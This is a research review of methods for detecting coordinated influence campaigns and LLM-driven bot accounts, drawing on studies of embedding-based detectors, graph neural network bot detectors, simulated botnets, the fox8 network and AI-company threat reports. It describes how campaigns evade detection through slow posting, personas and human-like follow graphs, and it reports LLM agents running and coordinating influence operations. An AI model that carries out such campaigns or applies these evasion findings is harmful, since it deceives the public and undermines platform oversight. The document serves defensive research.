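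- **Similar meaning** matches posts within six hours of each other whose embeddings are close. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings have similar lists, even in different languages.

The table gives each detector's AUC for campaigns of ten channels. Going down the table, each row removes one more kind of repetition, except the last, which changes the writing style instead.

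| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted within five minutes, with a link | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, without the link | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded by each channel | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded and spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
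| The same, with a vague claim that names nobody | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| The same, once a day instead of four times | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| The same, with each channel writing in its own persona | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Each of the first three detectors relies on a campaign repeating one particular thing, and drops to about chance or below when the campaign doesn't. The detector for similar wording declines more gradually. Its lowest AUC, 0.63, was for a campaign of only five channels. It also depended heavily on the invented names in the claims, since its AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.74 when a reworded claim named nobody.

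The detector for similar meaning had an AUC of 1.00 for all 18 kinds of campaign that posted their claim four times a day. These included campaigns in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, and campaigns during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, when genuine posts were most numerous. The detector caught 80% of the members while flagging at most 0.3% of the genuine channels. That rate is negligible among 195 channels, but among 100,000 it would mean up to 300 false alarms for every eight campaign channels caught.

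An operator who wants many accounts to make the same point can't easily keep their messages from being similar in meaning. In an earlier paper, *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), the same two researchers also argue for judging messages as a set, by how uniform their meaning, rhetoric and timing are, rather than asking whether an LLM wrote any single one.

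### When a campaign posts once a day

The campaigns that posted their claim once a day were much harder to find. The AUC was still 0.94 for reworded posts and 0.87 for personas, but average precision was only 0.32 and 0.18. The ten highest-ranked channels included, on average, one from the reworded campaign and 0.3 from the persona campaign.

The formula for w explains most of the difference. If a channel publishes ten ordinary posts and four campaign posts a day, and each campaign post matches one post on another member channel, w is the campaign's share of the channel's output, 4/14 or 0.29. With one campaign post a day, w is 1/11, or 0.09. The detector scores a channel by adding up its five strongest ties, which gives about 1.4 at four campaign posts a day and 0.45 at one.

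Genuine channels also resemble one another. In the first week of July 2025, the median score among 100 of them was 0.14, and one in ten scored above 0.44. The busy campaign's estimated score is far above that range, but the slow campaign's is about the same as those of the most repetitive tenth of genuine channels. Enough genuine channels therefore rank above the slow campaign to fill an analyst's list.

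The slow persona campaign also shows who would be on that list. Catching 80% of its members meant flagging 16.6% of the genuine channels. With 195 genuine channels and ten planted ones, that is about 32 false alarms for eight correct detections. The false alarms fell unevenly:

| Genuine channels, by perspective | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative commentary on geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
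| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the pattern to channels that relay the same news agencies and to state-aligned outlets that echo one another. But the bias depends on the detector. During the war in June, the detector for similar wording wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%), compared with 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, the exact rates mean little. Still, a platform couldn't correct the problem with one fixed allowance for each community, because the community at risk changes with the detector and the news.

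The dataset has gaps that affect these comparisons. It covers no Hebrew, Arabic or Persian channels. Israeli channels supplied only 5% of the messages about the conflict because the large Israeli outlets publish on Telegram in Hebrew. The researchers assigned the channels' political perspectives themselves. They also found many of the channels by following forwarded posts, which favours the pro-Russian and alternative channels that forward the most.

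The planted campaigns were simpler than many real ones. Their channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operations often use older accounts. A real operator may also combine tactics, respond to detection or employ human writers. The ordinary posts on the planted channels all came from the same day's headlines, so they may have been more alike than real cover posts would be, which would have made the campaigns easier to detect.

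### A background written by a language model

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated copy of the Telegram community. They used the LLM Qwen2.5-72B to simulate 100 of the channels, based on each one's description, sample posts and usual level of activity from March to May. Real messages from 20 official and state-media channels supplied the news. They then simulated June to August and compared the results with the real channels' posts.

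The simulated channels followed events fairly well. The correlation between the daily numbers of real and simulated posts about the conflict was 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a statistical model without an LLM. Nobody told the simulated channels that a war had begun on 13 June, but their posts about the conflict rose to 2.2 times the usual number, compared with 10.6 times for the real channels. The simulated channels also wrote about the conflict in 52% of their messages, compared with 27% for the real channels, and a simple classifier could tell their posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

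Every detector failed when the researchers planted campaigns in this simulation. One campaign posted reworded messages four times a day. The detector for similar meaning had identified this kind of campaign perfectly in real data, but in the simulation its AUC was 0.61 in one run and 0.58 in another. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, it had to flag more than half of the 120 other channels.

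The simulated background was the main reason. On similarity of meaning, the median score of an ordinary channel was 6.1 in the simulation and 0.14 among the same channels in reality. (A score can exceed 5 because one post may match several others.) All the simulated channels used the same model to react to the same headlines, so the whole community looked like one campaign.

The planted channels in the simulation also published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten. By the same calculation as before, that lowers a member's score from about 1.4 to 0.4, roughly the same as in the slow campaigns. This campaign would therefore probably have been hard to detect even against a real background. The uniform background explains why the AUC dropped almost to chance rather than to about 0.9.

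Antonakaki and Ioannidis see a warning here for real platforms, where more and more ordinary users write with the help of LLMs. But the simulation is an extreme case, because its channels had one model, no long-term memory and the same few sources of news, while real users have different models, instructions and interests. The experiment also doesn't show how much the variety of genuine posts has already shrunk. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that similarity can also arise among AI agents that nobody has told to cooperate.

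In some runs, a few simulated channels outside the campaign received its posts in their feeds. They seldom forwarded these posts but often restated the claims in their own words. In each of the two runs with a reworded campaign, 15 channels did this over a week, publishing 46 such posts in one run and 31 in the other. The detector flagged 11 of those 15 channels in each run, compared with about half of the rest. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they illustrate a general problem with detectors that compare meaning, which cannot distinguish a campaign's members from the people it has persuaded.

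### Organised, or merely like-minded?

Genuine communities produced the same kind of similarity long before LLMs. *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans' narrative framing fan the spread* examined Facebook posts about a doctor who had appeared at a press conference held by America's Frontline Doctors during the Covid-19 pandemic. Using a tool that treated links shared within 71 seconds of each other as unusually fast, the study found a network of 1,390 pages, groups and profiles, which shared about a third of their posts this way. According to the paper, these connections don't necessarily mean explicit coordination and could also come from highly mobilised people who watch the same news and one another.

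Some of the groups that Elmas and colleagues found in tweets about the Israel-Hamas war openly named or linked to the organisation or campaign behind their messages. One retweeted the press office, newspaper and outreach account of the Ahmadiyya, a Muslim community, and almost nobody outside that community. Another posted identical appeals for satellite internet in Gaza during a communications blackout. Graphs don't record this kind of disclosure, so someone has to read the posts.

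Angry or frightening language was not a reliable enough sign of misleading posts to replace reading them. Elmas and colleagues measured toxicity, fear and the number of misleading posts in each of 11 groups, and found no significant correlation between any two of these measures. The most toxic group, which amplified the Islamist organisation Hizb ut-Tahrir, spread none of the twelve misleading posts. A group that amplified an Indian fact-checking organisation spread five of them, in neutral language. With so few groups, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but these two cases show that filtering by tone would produce serious errors.

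They also measured what share of an account's retweets came from a group. The eight accounts around the fact-checking organisation provided 29% of all the retweets it received in the dataset, while the group around an Indonesian news account provided only 6% of that account's retweets. A high share can mean that an operator is making an account look more popular than it is, or that a small organisation has a few loyal supporters, so it is a reason to investigate but not proof of manipulation.

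Other researchers look for behaviour that genuine supporters have little reason to imitate. According to *Attentional DoS* (2026), a 2025 study by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues distinguished campaigns from organic trends by posts that appeared at the same moment and then vanished at once. Fans who want to celebrate a singer would normally leave their posts up. This method works only against campaigns that delete their posts, and an operator who wants people to read a message has no need to delete it.

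*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* compares accounts by how their habits change over time. It converts each account's posts, retweets, replies and pauses into a string of symbols, cuts the string into short segments and measures how far each segment departs from the account's earlier behaviour. Accounts in the same campaign changed in very similar ways, and these changes differed between campaigns. Because the comparison doesn't depend on shared words, links or hashtags, it could still reveal coordination when an LLM writes every post afresh. In two of the four largest campaigns, however, the pattern of actions differed only slightly from that of ordinary accounts. The method also needs labelled examples.

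A platform that can't establish whether a group is authentic could still estimate how much influence it has. Di Marco and colleagues estimated how far coordinated accounts spread messages to other people. In the 2019 UK general election, the accounts were merely similar and might have been genuine, and they had little influence. The influence of state-backed operations varied widely. Some were so well placed in the retweet network that they reached as many people as its most central accounts would have.

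Better evidence of organisation may come from data that users never see, such as shared devices, or from how a post reached the platform. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) uses the app that sent each tweet as a trace. The 43 operations it examined used 3,877 different apps in total, and the study concentrates on apps that particular campaigns used rather than general-purpose ones. Strangers with the same opinions may well share the same article, but they are unlikely to post through the same obscure app. The study relied on archives of suspended accounts that Twitter once gave to researchers but no longer provides.

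## Do bot detectors that read the follow graph recognise LLM-driven accounts?

Co-action networks reveal groups of accounts, while bot detectors classify each account as a human or a bot, meaning an account that software operates. An LLM-driven account is a bot, so a detector that recognised it would not need to find its partners first. Some bot detectors are graph neural networks that use the follow graph as well as profiles and posts, and researchers have tested them on LLM-driven accounts from simulations.

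### Following and being followed

*BotRGCN* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) treats the accounts a user follows and the user's followers as two separate groups of neighbours, because users choose whom they follow but anyone can acquire bot followers. The detector starts from the account's own features. A language model converts the account's description and tweets into numbers, and the detector adds six counts, including followers, accounts followed and days active, and eleven yes-or-no properties, such as whether Twitter had verified the account.

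BotRGCN then updates each account's list of numbers, x_i, in two rounds of message passing:

x_i′ = Θ_self x_i + Θ_following × (average of x_j over the accounts that i follows) + Θ_follower × (average of x_j over i's followers)

Each Θ is a table of learned weights. Suppose a feature is 1 for bots and 0 for humans, except that one bot has disguised itself and also has a value of 0. This bot follows 100 accounts, 40 of them bots, and has 100 human followers. A singer follows 100 humans and has 100 followers, 40 of them bots. A network that pooled all the links would give both accounts a neighbour average of 0.2. If BotRGCN learns a weight of 1 for accounts followed and 0.1 for followers, it gives the singer 0.04 and the disguised bot 0.4.

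RGT, short for relational graph transformer, replaces the plain averages with weighted ones. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneity-aware Twitter Bot Detection with Relational Graph Transformers*, argue that a large news outlet influences its neighbours more than an ordinary user does, so neighbours should not all count equally. For each type of link, RGT scores how relevant each neighbour is to the account and divides by the total. Three neighbours with scores of 6, 2 and 2 get weights of 60%, 20% and 20%. RGT then mixes the weighted average, u, with the account's own list, x:

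h = tanh(u) × z + x × (1 − z)

The tanh function maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. RGT computes the gate, z, from u and x, and its value lies between 0 and 1. Finally, RGT combines the results for the two types of link, using the same weights for every account.

On TwiBot-20, a collection of labelled Twitter accounts, RGT classified 86.6% of the test accounts correctly and BotRGCN 84.6%. The test set had only about 1,180 accounts, so the gap is about 24 accounts. In a later run, BotRGCN scored 85.8%, which reduced the gap to nine or ten accounts.

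### An account with no neighbours

If an account follows nobody and has no followers, both averages in BotRGCN's formula drop out. Each round then only multiplies the account's own list by a table of weights:

x_i′ = Θ_self x_i

In RGT, u becomes 0, so h = x × (1 − z), and z now depends only on x. Both detectors therefore classify the account using only its own profile, counts and posts.

Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) estimated how good such a classifier is by removing the graph from both detectors, using the TwiBot-20 dataset and a larger one, TwiBot-22.

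| Detector | TwiBot-20 accuracy | Without the graph | TwiBot-22 F1 | Without the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | 85.7% | 82.6% | 0.575 | 0.412 |
| RGT | 86.6% | 82.6% | 0.429 | 0.412 |

Without the graph, BotRGCN and RGT had identical scores, as expected, because both convert an account's features into numbers in the same way. The graph added only three or four points of accuracy on TwiBot-20. On TwiBot-22, it helped BotRGCN much more than RGT.

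A graph neural network can nevertheless distinguish an isolated account from a connected one. Suppose a bot with no neighbours and a human with two have identical profiles and posts. Every account has a feature value of 1, and in each round the network adds the neighbours' values to the account's own, with every weight set to 1. After one round the human has 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the bot still has 1, so a threshold of 2 separates them. The detector will learn that threshold only if the isolated accounts in its training data were mostly bots.

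The follower and following counts give the detector similar information more directly. They also record how many neighbours an account has on Twitter, which an average can't show.

### What the TwiBot datasets contain

For *TwiBot-20*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) collected data on 229,573 users between July and September 2020. They started from 40 accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, such as Nancy Pelosi's and Amazon's, and moved outwards along follow links for up to three steps. They recorded each user's profile and up to 200 recent tweets. Only 11,826 users are labelled, 6,589 as bots and 5,237 as humans. The rest are included to extend the follow graph.

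Five crowdworkers judged each account, and the researchers accepted a label if four agreed. If fewer agreed, the researchers sent the account direct messages with simple questions and judged the replies. They examined the remaining cases themselves and discarded any on which they couldn't agree. They automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

TwiBot-22 dates from early 2022 and has a million users, 139,943 of them labelled as bots. Its graph also contains tweets, lists and hashtags, for a total of 92.9 million nodes and 170 million edges. The edges are of 14 types, including following, liking, retweeting and mentioning. Only 3.7 million of them are follow links between users, or about four per user, compared with 35 per user in the 2009 copy of Twitter that FRAUDAR searched. The number is low partly because the researchers added only six neighbours of each account they expanded,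 so an account with few links in TwiBot-22 may have many on Twitter.

Because labelling a million accounts by hand was impractical, five experts judged each of 1,000 accounts, and the researchers trained seven classifiers on 800 of these. They labelled the remaining accounts by combining the classifiers' more confident predictions with eight handwritten rules, based on clues such as spam keywords and verification. The labels agreed with the experts on 90.5% of the 200 accounts held back for checking. If that rate applied to the whole dataset, about 95,000 labels would be wrong, while 139,943 accounts are labelled as bots.

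Three of the seven classifiers were graph neural networks, and one of those was the same type as BotRGCN. BotRGCN may therefore lead on TwiBot-22 partly because a similar network helped produce the labels.

BotRGCN's accuracy on TwiBot-22 was 79.7%, the highest of the 35 methods that Feng and colleagues tested. But 86% of the accounts in TwiBot-22 are labelled human, so if the test accounts had the same mix, a detector that labelled every account human would have been more accurate. F1 is more informative, and BotRGCN's was below 0.6.

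### One question about verification

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, tested whether detectors that score well on Twitter bot datasets are actually good at finding bots. They trained decision trees with at most four levels of yes-or-no questions and compared them with the best published detectors. On TwiBot-20, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy.

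How Feng and colleagues built the dataset probably explains this. Their search started from well-known accounts, which tend to follow other verified accounts, and every verified account it reached was labelled human. BotRGCN and RGT both use verification as a feature. Without the graph, they were 82.6% accurate, hardly better than the single question. BotRGCN's performance also depended most on the group of yes-or-no properties that includes verification.

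A one-question classifier based on the word "earthquake" was 98% accurate on an older dataset, Cresci-2017, because the dataset's genuine users came from a project that collected tweets about natural disasters. Hays and colleagues had first guessed at a different project by some of the same researchers, but Stefano Cresci and his co-authors replied with the correct origin and confirmed the link to disasters.

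A detector that has learned how one dataset was assembled should fail on others. Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on all the datasets except one and tested it on that one. When they left out TwiBot-20, accuracy was 52%. The main exceptions to this poor performance were datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. The test used only four counts per account, such as followers and tweets, so it doesn't show that a graph neural network would fail as badly.

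Hays and colleagues did not examine TwiBot-22. Feng and colleagues tested how well detectors transferred between ten communities within it, and BotRGCN did best on average. But the same process was used to label all ten communities, so the test can't show whether a detector would work on accounts that someone else collected and labelled.

Other critics doubt that people can label bots at all. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) argues that studies based on Botometer, a public tool that scores how bot-like an account is, have been studying false positives. It recommends ignoring claims about the number or influence of bots unless researchers publish the account IDs for others to check. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to think an account is a bot if they reject its opinions. In one older test, crowdworkers correctly identified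 fewer than 24% of social spambots.

### Simulated botnets with known members

A simulation avoids the labelling problem, because the researchers know which accounts they created. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,907 real Reddit users with 1,000 LLM-driven accounts in a dataset named BotSim-24. GPT-4o mini wrote the bots' posts and chose which posts and comments to answer. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics, while also discussing ordinary news. Nothing the bots wrote appeared on Reddit.

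The best-known text detector in the comparison reads a user's posts with a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model. It was 50.8% accurate on BotSim-24, less than the 65.6% that labelling every account human would have given. Among the graph-based detectors, BotRGCN was 89.9% accurate, with an F1 of 0.867. RGT reached 82.3%, and GCN, which treats all links alike, reached 72.7%. Qiao and colleagues also asked LLMs to judge the accounts from their text. GPT-4 Turbo with five labelled examples was 71% accurate, and the other combinations of model and examples scored between 39% and 60%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so a current one might do better.

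The links in BotSim-24 are based on comments rather than follows. Two users have a link if one replied to the other's post or comment, or if both commented in the same thread at different levels. There are 46,518 links among 2,907 accounts, so the typical account had plenty of neighbours. However, the human comments came from an archive, so bots could reply to humans but no human could reply to a bot.

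Qiao and colleagues attribute the graph detectors' success to the absence of human replies to bots. In a network that passes messages from the author of a reply to its recipient, a bot would receive messages only from other bots, while humans would receive them from both. If bots have a value of 1 and humans 0, every bot that gets replies has a neighbour average of exactly 1. BotRGCN also trained on accounts from the same simulation, so it had the opportunity to learn this pattern.

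To check the explanation, Qiao and colleagues reversed the direction of randomly chosen links, which created replies from humans to bots. As the share of reversed links rose, detection at first got worse and later recovered. Humans do respond to bots on real platforms, but not often. Links from humans to bots made up 0%, 2.4% and 14.7% of equal samples from three Twitter datasets. The researchers expect that share to grow as bots become more convincing, which would weaken graph detectors.

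### OASIS and EvoBot

Two other simulations have been used to test bot detectors, although neither was built for that. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *OASIS*, a simulator of X and Reddit that can run up to a million LLM-based users, to study how information and opinions spread. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), not every action in it calls an LLM. The standard version doesn't support coordinated action, according to *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), so it simulates a population of LLM-driven accounts but not a coordinated campaign.

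*Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025) describes EvoBot, an LLM-based account trained alongside a detector, with each adapting to the other. The detector also improved, so training a detector on new kinds of account can recover some of the lost performance, at least in a controlled setting.

In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on these simulations. The table gives accuracy for three graph detectors and a text detector of the type that did poorly on BotSim-24.

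| Simulated accounts | Text | GCN | RGT | BotRGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotSim-24 | 50.8% | 72.7% | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| OASIS | 68.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 82.7% |
| EvoBot | 58.8% | 78.1% | 80.3% | 88.5% |

BotRGCN was the most accurate of the four detectors on all three simulations, and the text detector was the least accurate. This is probably because the simulated accounts had hardly any social ties. Bu and colleagues found that in human follow networks, about 92% of pairs of accounts could reach each other through a chain of five or fewer follows. In the simulations, fewer than 2% of pairs could reach each other through a chain of any length, because most accounts were isolated. Most EvoBot accounts had one follower and none had more than four.

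A detector trained on TwiBot-22 would probably have learned from a similar pattern, because Bu and colleagues found that bots in the two TwiBot datasets also formed almost no tightly connected groups. Having few links would then count as evidence of a bot, whatever the account posted.

This kind of isolation is a weakness of the simulations more than of fake accounts in general. The Sybils in Renren's largest component, for example, had many links to genuine users. An operator who wants an audience has a reason to acquire such links, so a simulated account with no audience is unusually easy for a graph detector to identify.

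### A follow graph that resembles a human one

Bu and colleagues also tested the detectors on a simulated botnet whose follow graph resembled a human one. BotRGCN's accuracy was between 70.5% and 72.4%, and the text detector's was between 46.7% and 50.8%.

The best evidence that the links caused the drop is that BotRGCN's accuracy was between 86.2% and 87.5% on versions of the botnet without the human-like links and interactions. The versions with and without them used the same language models, so better writing can't explain the difference.

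The size of the drop is less certain, partly because the comparison with earlier simulations has flaws. Bu and colleagues describe training every detector on TwiBot-22 and testing it on each simulation. But all 20 of their scores for BotSim-24 are identical to those that Qiao and colleagues obtained by training and testing within BotSim-24, so the 89.9% in the table almost certainly does not come from a detector trained on TwiBot-22. Seven of the eight scores for profile-only detectors are also the same for EvoBot as for one version of the new botnet, which suggests a copying error. The BotRGCN scores for OASIS and EvoBot are not duplicated in this way.

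Training on one dataset and testing on another is a fair way to imitate a detector meeting a new kind of account. But a failure in this test may not be due to deception, because bot detectors often transfer badly even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In this experiment, BotRGCN had an F1 of only 0.584 on TwiBot-22 itself, so it was a weak detector even before it was tested on the new botnet. Its F1 on the botnet was higher, between 0.626 and 0.676.

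That apparent improvement comes from the mix of accounts. Half of the 2,000 accounts in the test were bots, compared with 14% in TwiBot-22. When half the accounts are bots, a detector that flagged every account would have an F1 of 0.667, so F1 is a poor measure of skill here. Accuracy is easier to interpret, because guessing would give 50%.

Accuracy and F1 together allow an estimate of the detector's mistakes, provided that the F1 scores refer to the bots.

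| Test | Bots caught | Humans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 75% | 10% |
| Human-like botnet, smaller language model | 58% | 13% |
| Human-like botnet, larger language model | 49% | 8% |

The human-like follow graph mainly caused BotRGCN to miss more bots. The rate of false alarms changed much less, presumably because the humans were ordinary Twitter users in each case. In all three cases, if one account in 100 on a platform belonged to such a botnet, only 4% to 7% of the accounts that BotRGCN flagged would be bots. That would make it unsuitable for banning accounts, even in the easier simulation.

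The botnet was also small, and it used small language models, the 1.7-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Larger models would probably write better posts, but the text detector's performance was already close to chance. It is unknown whether larger models would produce a more convincing network. Bu and colleagues report that their approach has problems above about 2,000 accounts, because the model can no longer process the whole network.

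Bu and colleagues note that a botnet with realistic internal links may still be cut off from the rest of the social graph, and they suggest the number of follows as a possible clue. Sybil defences look for such closed regions. BotRGCN doesn't measure how closed a region is, because each of its two rounds only averages over an account's direct neighbours. It can therefore fail to distinguish an account surrounded by convincing bots from one surrounded by real users.

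### Newer detectors and datasets

One response is to add evidence that changes over time. *BotDMM* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that distinguishes humans, traditional bots and LLM-driven accounts. It tracks an account's posts, follows and unfollows through a series of snapshots. It also converts each post into a small graph of its meaning, with concepts as nodes and the relations between them as edges. A human sentence and an LLM's rewording can look equally natural but have slightly different graphs. The detector learns separate summaries of content and links, and a training constraint discourages the two from duplicating each other. Duan and colleagues report that it outperformed the best existing detectors.

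The history of an account's links may help detect a bot that looks ordinary on any one day, since a human's friendships accumulate over years. But a detector's good score on one collection of LLM-driven accounts doesn't reliably predict its score on another. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 215 papers from 2019 to 2024. Some found detection accuracy above 98%, while others found that up to 29.6% of LLM-enhanced bots escaped detection.

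Newer datasets have not yet filled the gap. The MISBOT dataset, from *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024), labels misinformation and bots and includes comments and reposts, but it has no friendship links. Its bot labels are about as accurate as crowdsourced ones and may miss some bots. *BotVerse* (2026) combines simulated accounts with real data from the social network Bluesky. It allows safe study of LLM-driven accounts, but humans on Bluesky don't respond to the simulated accounts.

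Qiao and colleagues describe 1,140 real accounts whose tweets revealed that an LLM was writing for them. That dataset contains only text, so it can't test a follow-graph detector. Qiao and colleagues propose bringing real people into a simulated platform, where they could follow, answer or ignore the bots. This would supply the links from humans to bots that BotSim-24 lacks and measure how many of them a convincing LLM-driven account can attract.

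## What patterns do LLM-driven accounts leave when they coordinate?

Real operations are a better guide than simulated botnets to how LLM-driven accounts coordinate, because the designers of a simulation choose how its accounts are linked. But published reports on real operations seldom describe the links between accounts. The most detailed measurements are of fox8, a network that used ChatGPT on Twitter (now X) in 2023.

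### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found the network because its software sometimes tweeted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which mentions being an AI language model. They searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had used it between October 2022 and April 2023. Most were probably people quoting ChatGPT, but some kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Registration records showed that all three sites were set up within two days in February 2023.

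Of the accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of the sites. This group is called the fox8 botnet, after one of those sites. All 1,140 came from the search for refusals, so the count leaves out any member that never posted one.

The accounts Yang and Menczer studied followed one another. On average, each followed about 13 others in the group and was followed by about as many. These numbers varied little between accounts, whereas genuine follower counts vary widely, with many small values and a few very large ones. Yang and Menczer concluded that someone had engineered the links.

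The network would not stand out by the measures that graph detectors use, although it is dense compared with a random set of strangers and they describe it as very dense. The average account had 74 followers and followed 140 accounts, and only about 27 of these 214 link endpoints belonged to links with other members. The group's conductance was therefore about 0.87, far above the low values that Sybil defences look for. By FRAUDAR's way of counting, the group had about 7 edges per node, compared with 18 for the whole Twitter graph of 2009. If the count missed some members, the true conductance would be lower by an unknown amount.

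Replies were more revealing. The researchers compared the botnet with the other 7,972 accounts that had posted the phrase, many of which presumably shared an interest in AI. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, versus 0.016% in the comparison group. Retweets showed a similar pattern.

Most of the accounts also had a similar mix of activity, fairly close to the group's average of 26% original posts, 36% replies and 38% retweets or quotes. Human accounts varied much more. Yang and Menczer suspect that a single program chose the type and frequency of each account's actions, and that ChatGPT only wrote the text. If so, the uniformity came from the program, and an operator who let an LLM choose the actions might not reproduce it.

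Detectors that examined accounts individually did badly. Botometer missed nearly all of the bots. An OpenAI text classifier separated the bots from an equal number of humans with an F1 of 0.84, but at the same threshold it flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts. The researchers checked the 250 highest-scoring random accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious.

Links to the three websites made up about 3% of the accounts' tweets, or four or five tweets per account. A co-action network would probably have connected the accounts through these links, because hardly anyone else shared the sites. But the researchers had used the links to select the accounts, so they can't also use them to test that method.

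### How AI companies found later operations

AI companies have evidence that outside researchers lack, because they can see what operators ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for political clients in several countries. Claude, Anthropic's LLM, wrote the accounts' replies and also decided whether they should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, so they were LLM-driven in the full sense, unlike the fox8 accounts.

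The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, and none of their posts went viral. Anthropic found the service by using tools that summarise large numbers of conversations with Claude and classifiers that detect harmful requests. Anthropic doesn't mention using graph analysis or say whether the accounts followed one another.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents nine further influence operations. The table covers four of them.

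| Operation | Accounts | How Anthropic found it | Signs of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | About 70 X accounts for the sites and more than 250 that commented | Its investigations into influence operations in the region | Shared web hosting, similar articles minutes apart, accounts created in the same two months |
| Istanbul company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | About 1,000 on X | Its own detection systems | One dashboard for managing all the accounts |
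| One operator promoting Kenyan politicians | Not given | A tip from OpenAI | Batches of exactly 50 posts with shared hashtags |
| Network aligned with the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Not given | Its own investigations | A shared AI agent, coordinated posting times on Instagram |

A social platform could have seen the creation dates, hashtags and posting times, but not the dashboard or the shared agent. The Malaysian network's software also made its accounts look real for a while before using them, which would weaken any detector that flags accounts for lacking history.

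The French case is the clearest example of timing and content exposing a network that used an LLM. On 11 September 2025, its websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. The operator had used Claude to adjust the tone of one story for different audiences, although Claude could have written a different article for each site. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, so this incident may not be typical.

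In the MEK case, Anthropic found that the people running the campaign shared an AI agent with stored instructions, including approved sources and banned words, and that every workspace followed the same playbook. It found no shared account infrastructure and no visible signs of coordination among them. Anthropic notes that the people producing content in such a setup don't need to know one another. Accounts run this way could spread the same message without following or replying to each other.

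Operators have also described their work to ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert campaigns. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another set of accounts that used ChatGPT to write work reports, which revealed the operators' concerns about security. The operators also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

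In a case called "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI reported that X accounts from two separate clusters had quoted the same post by an unrelated user, which is the kind of link a co-action network records. One account had also posted images that an earlier operation's accounts had shared, but OpenAI considered the shared images insufficient to prove a connection between the two operations.

Some operations hardly need a network of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community. Paganini (2026) notes in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* that the campaign relied on building a credible-looking institution rather than on many bots.

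These cases are not a representative sample. Yang and Menczer could find fox8 only because its operator failed to filter out the refusals, and they expect other operators to be more careful or to use open models without such safeguards. An AI company can find only operators who use its own models, and it has no conversations to examine when an operator runs an open model privately. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators sometimes use different models at different stages, so each company may see only part of an operation.

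### Ten campaign agents in a network of fifty

In a simulation, researchers can control what the accounts know about one another. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulates an X-like platform with 50 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B. Ten of them had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign's message and half opposed. Over 50 rounds, the agents could post, comment, re-share and follow one another.

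The researchers ran the simulation three times under each of three conditions. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which another agent condensed into a shared list of five.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
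|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Density (share of possible links within the team that existed) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 | – |
| Reciprocity (how often links ran both ways) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | – |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
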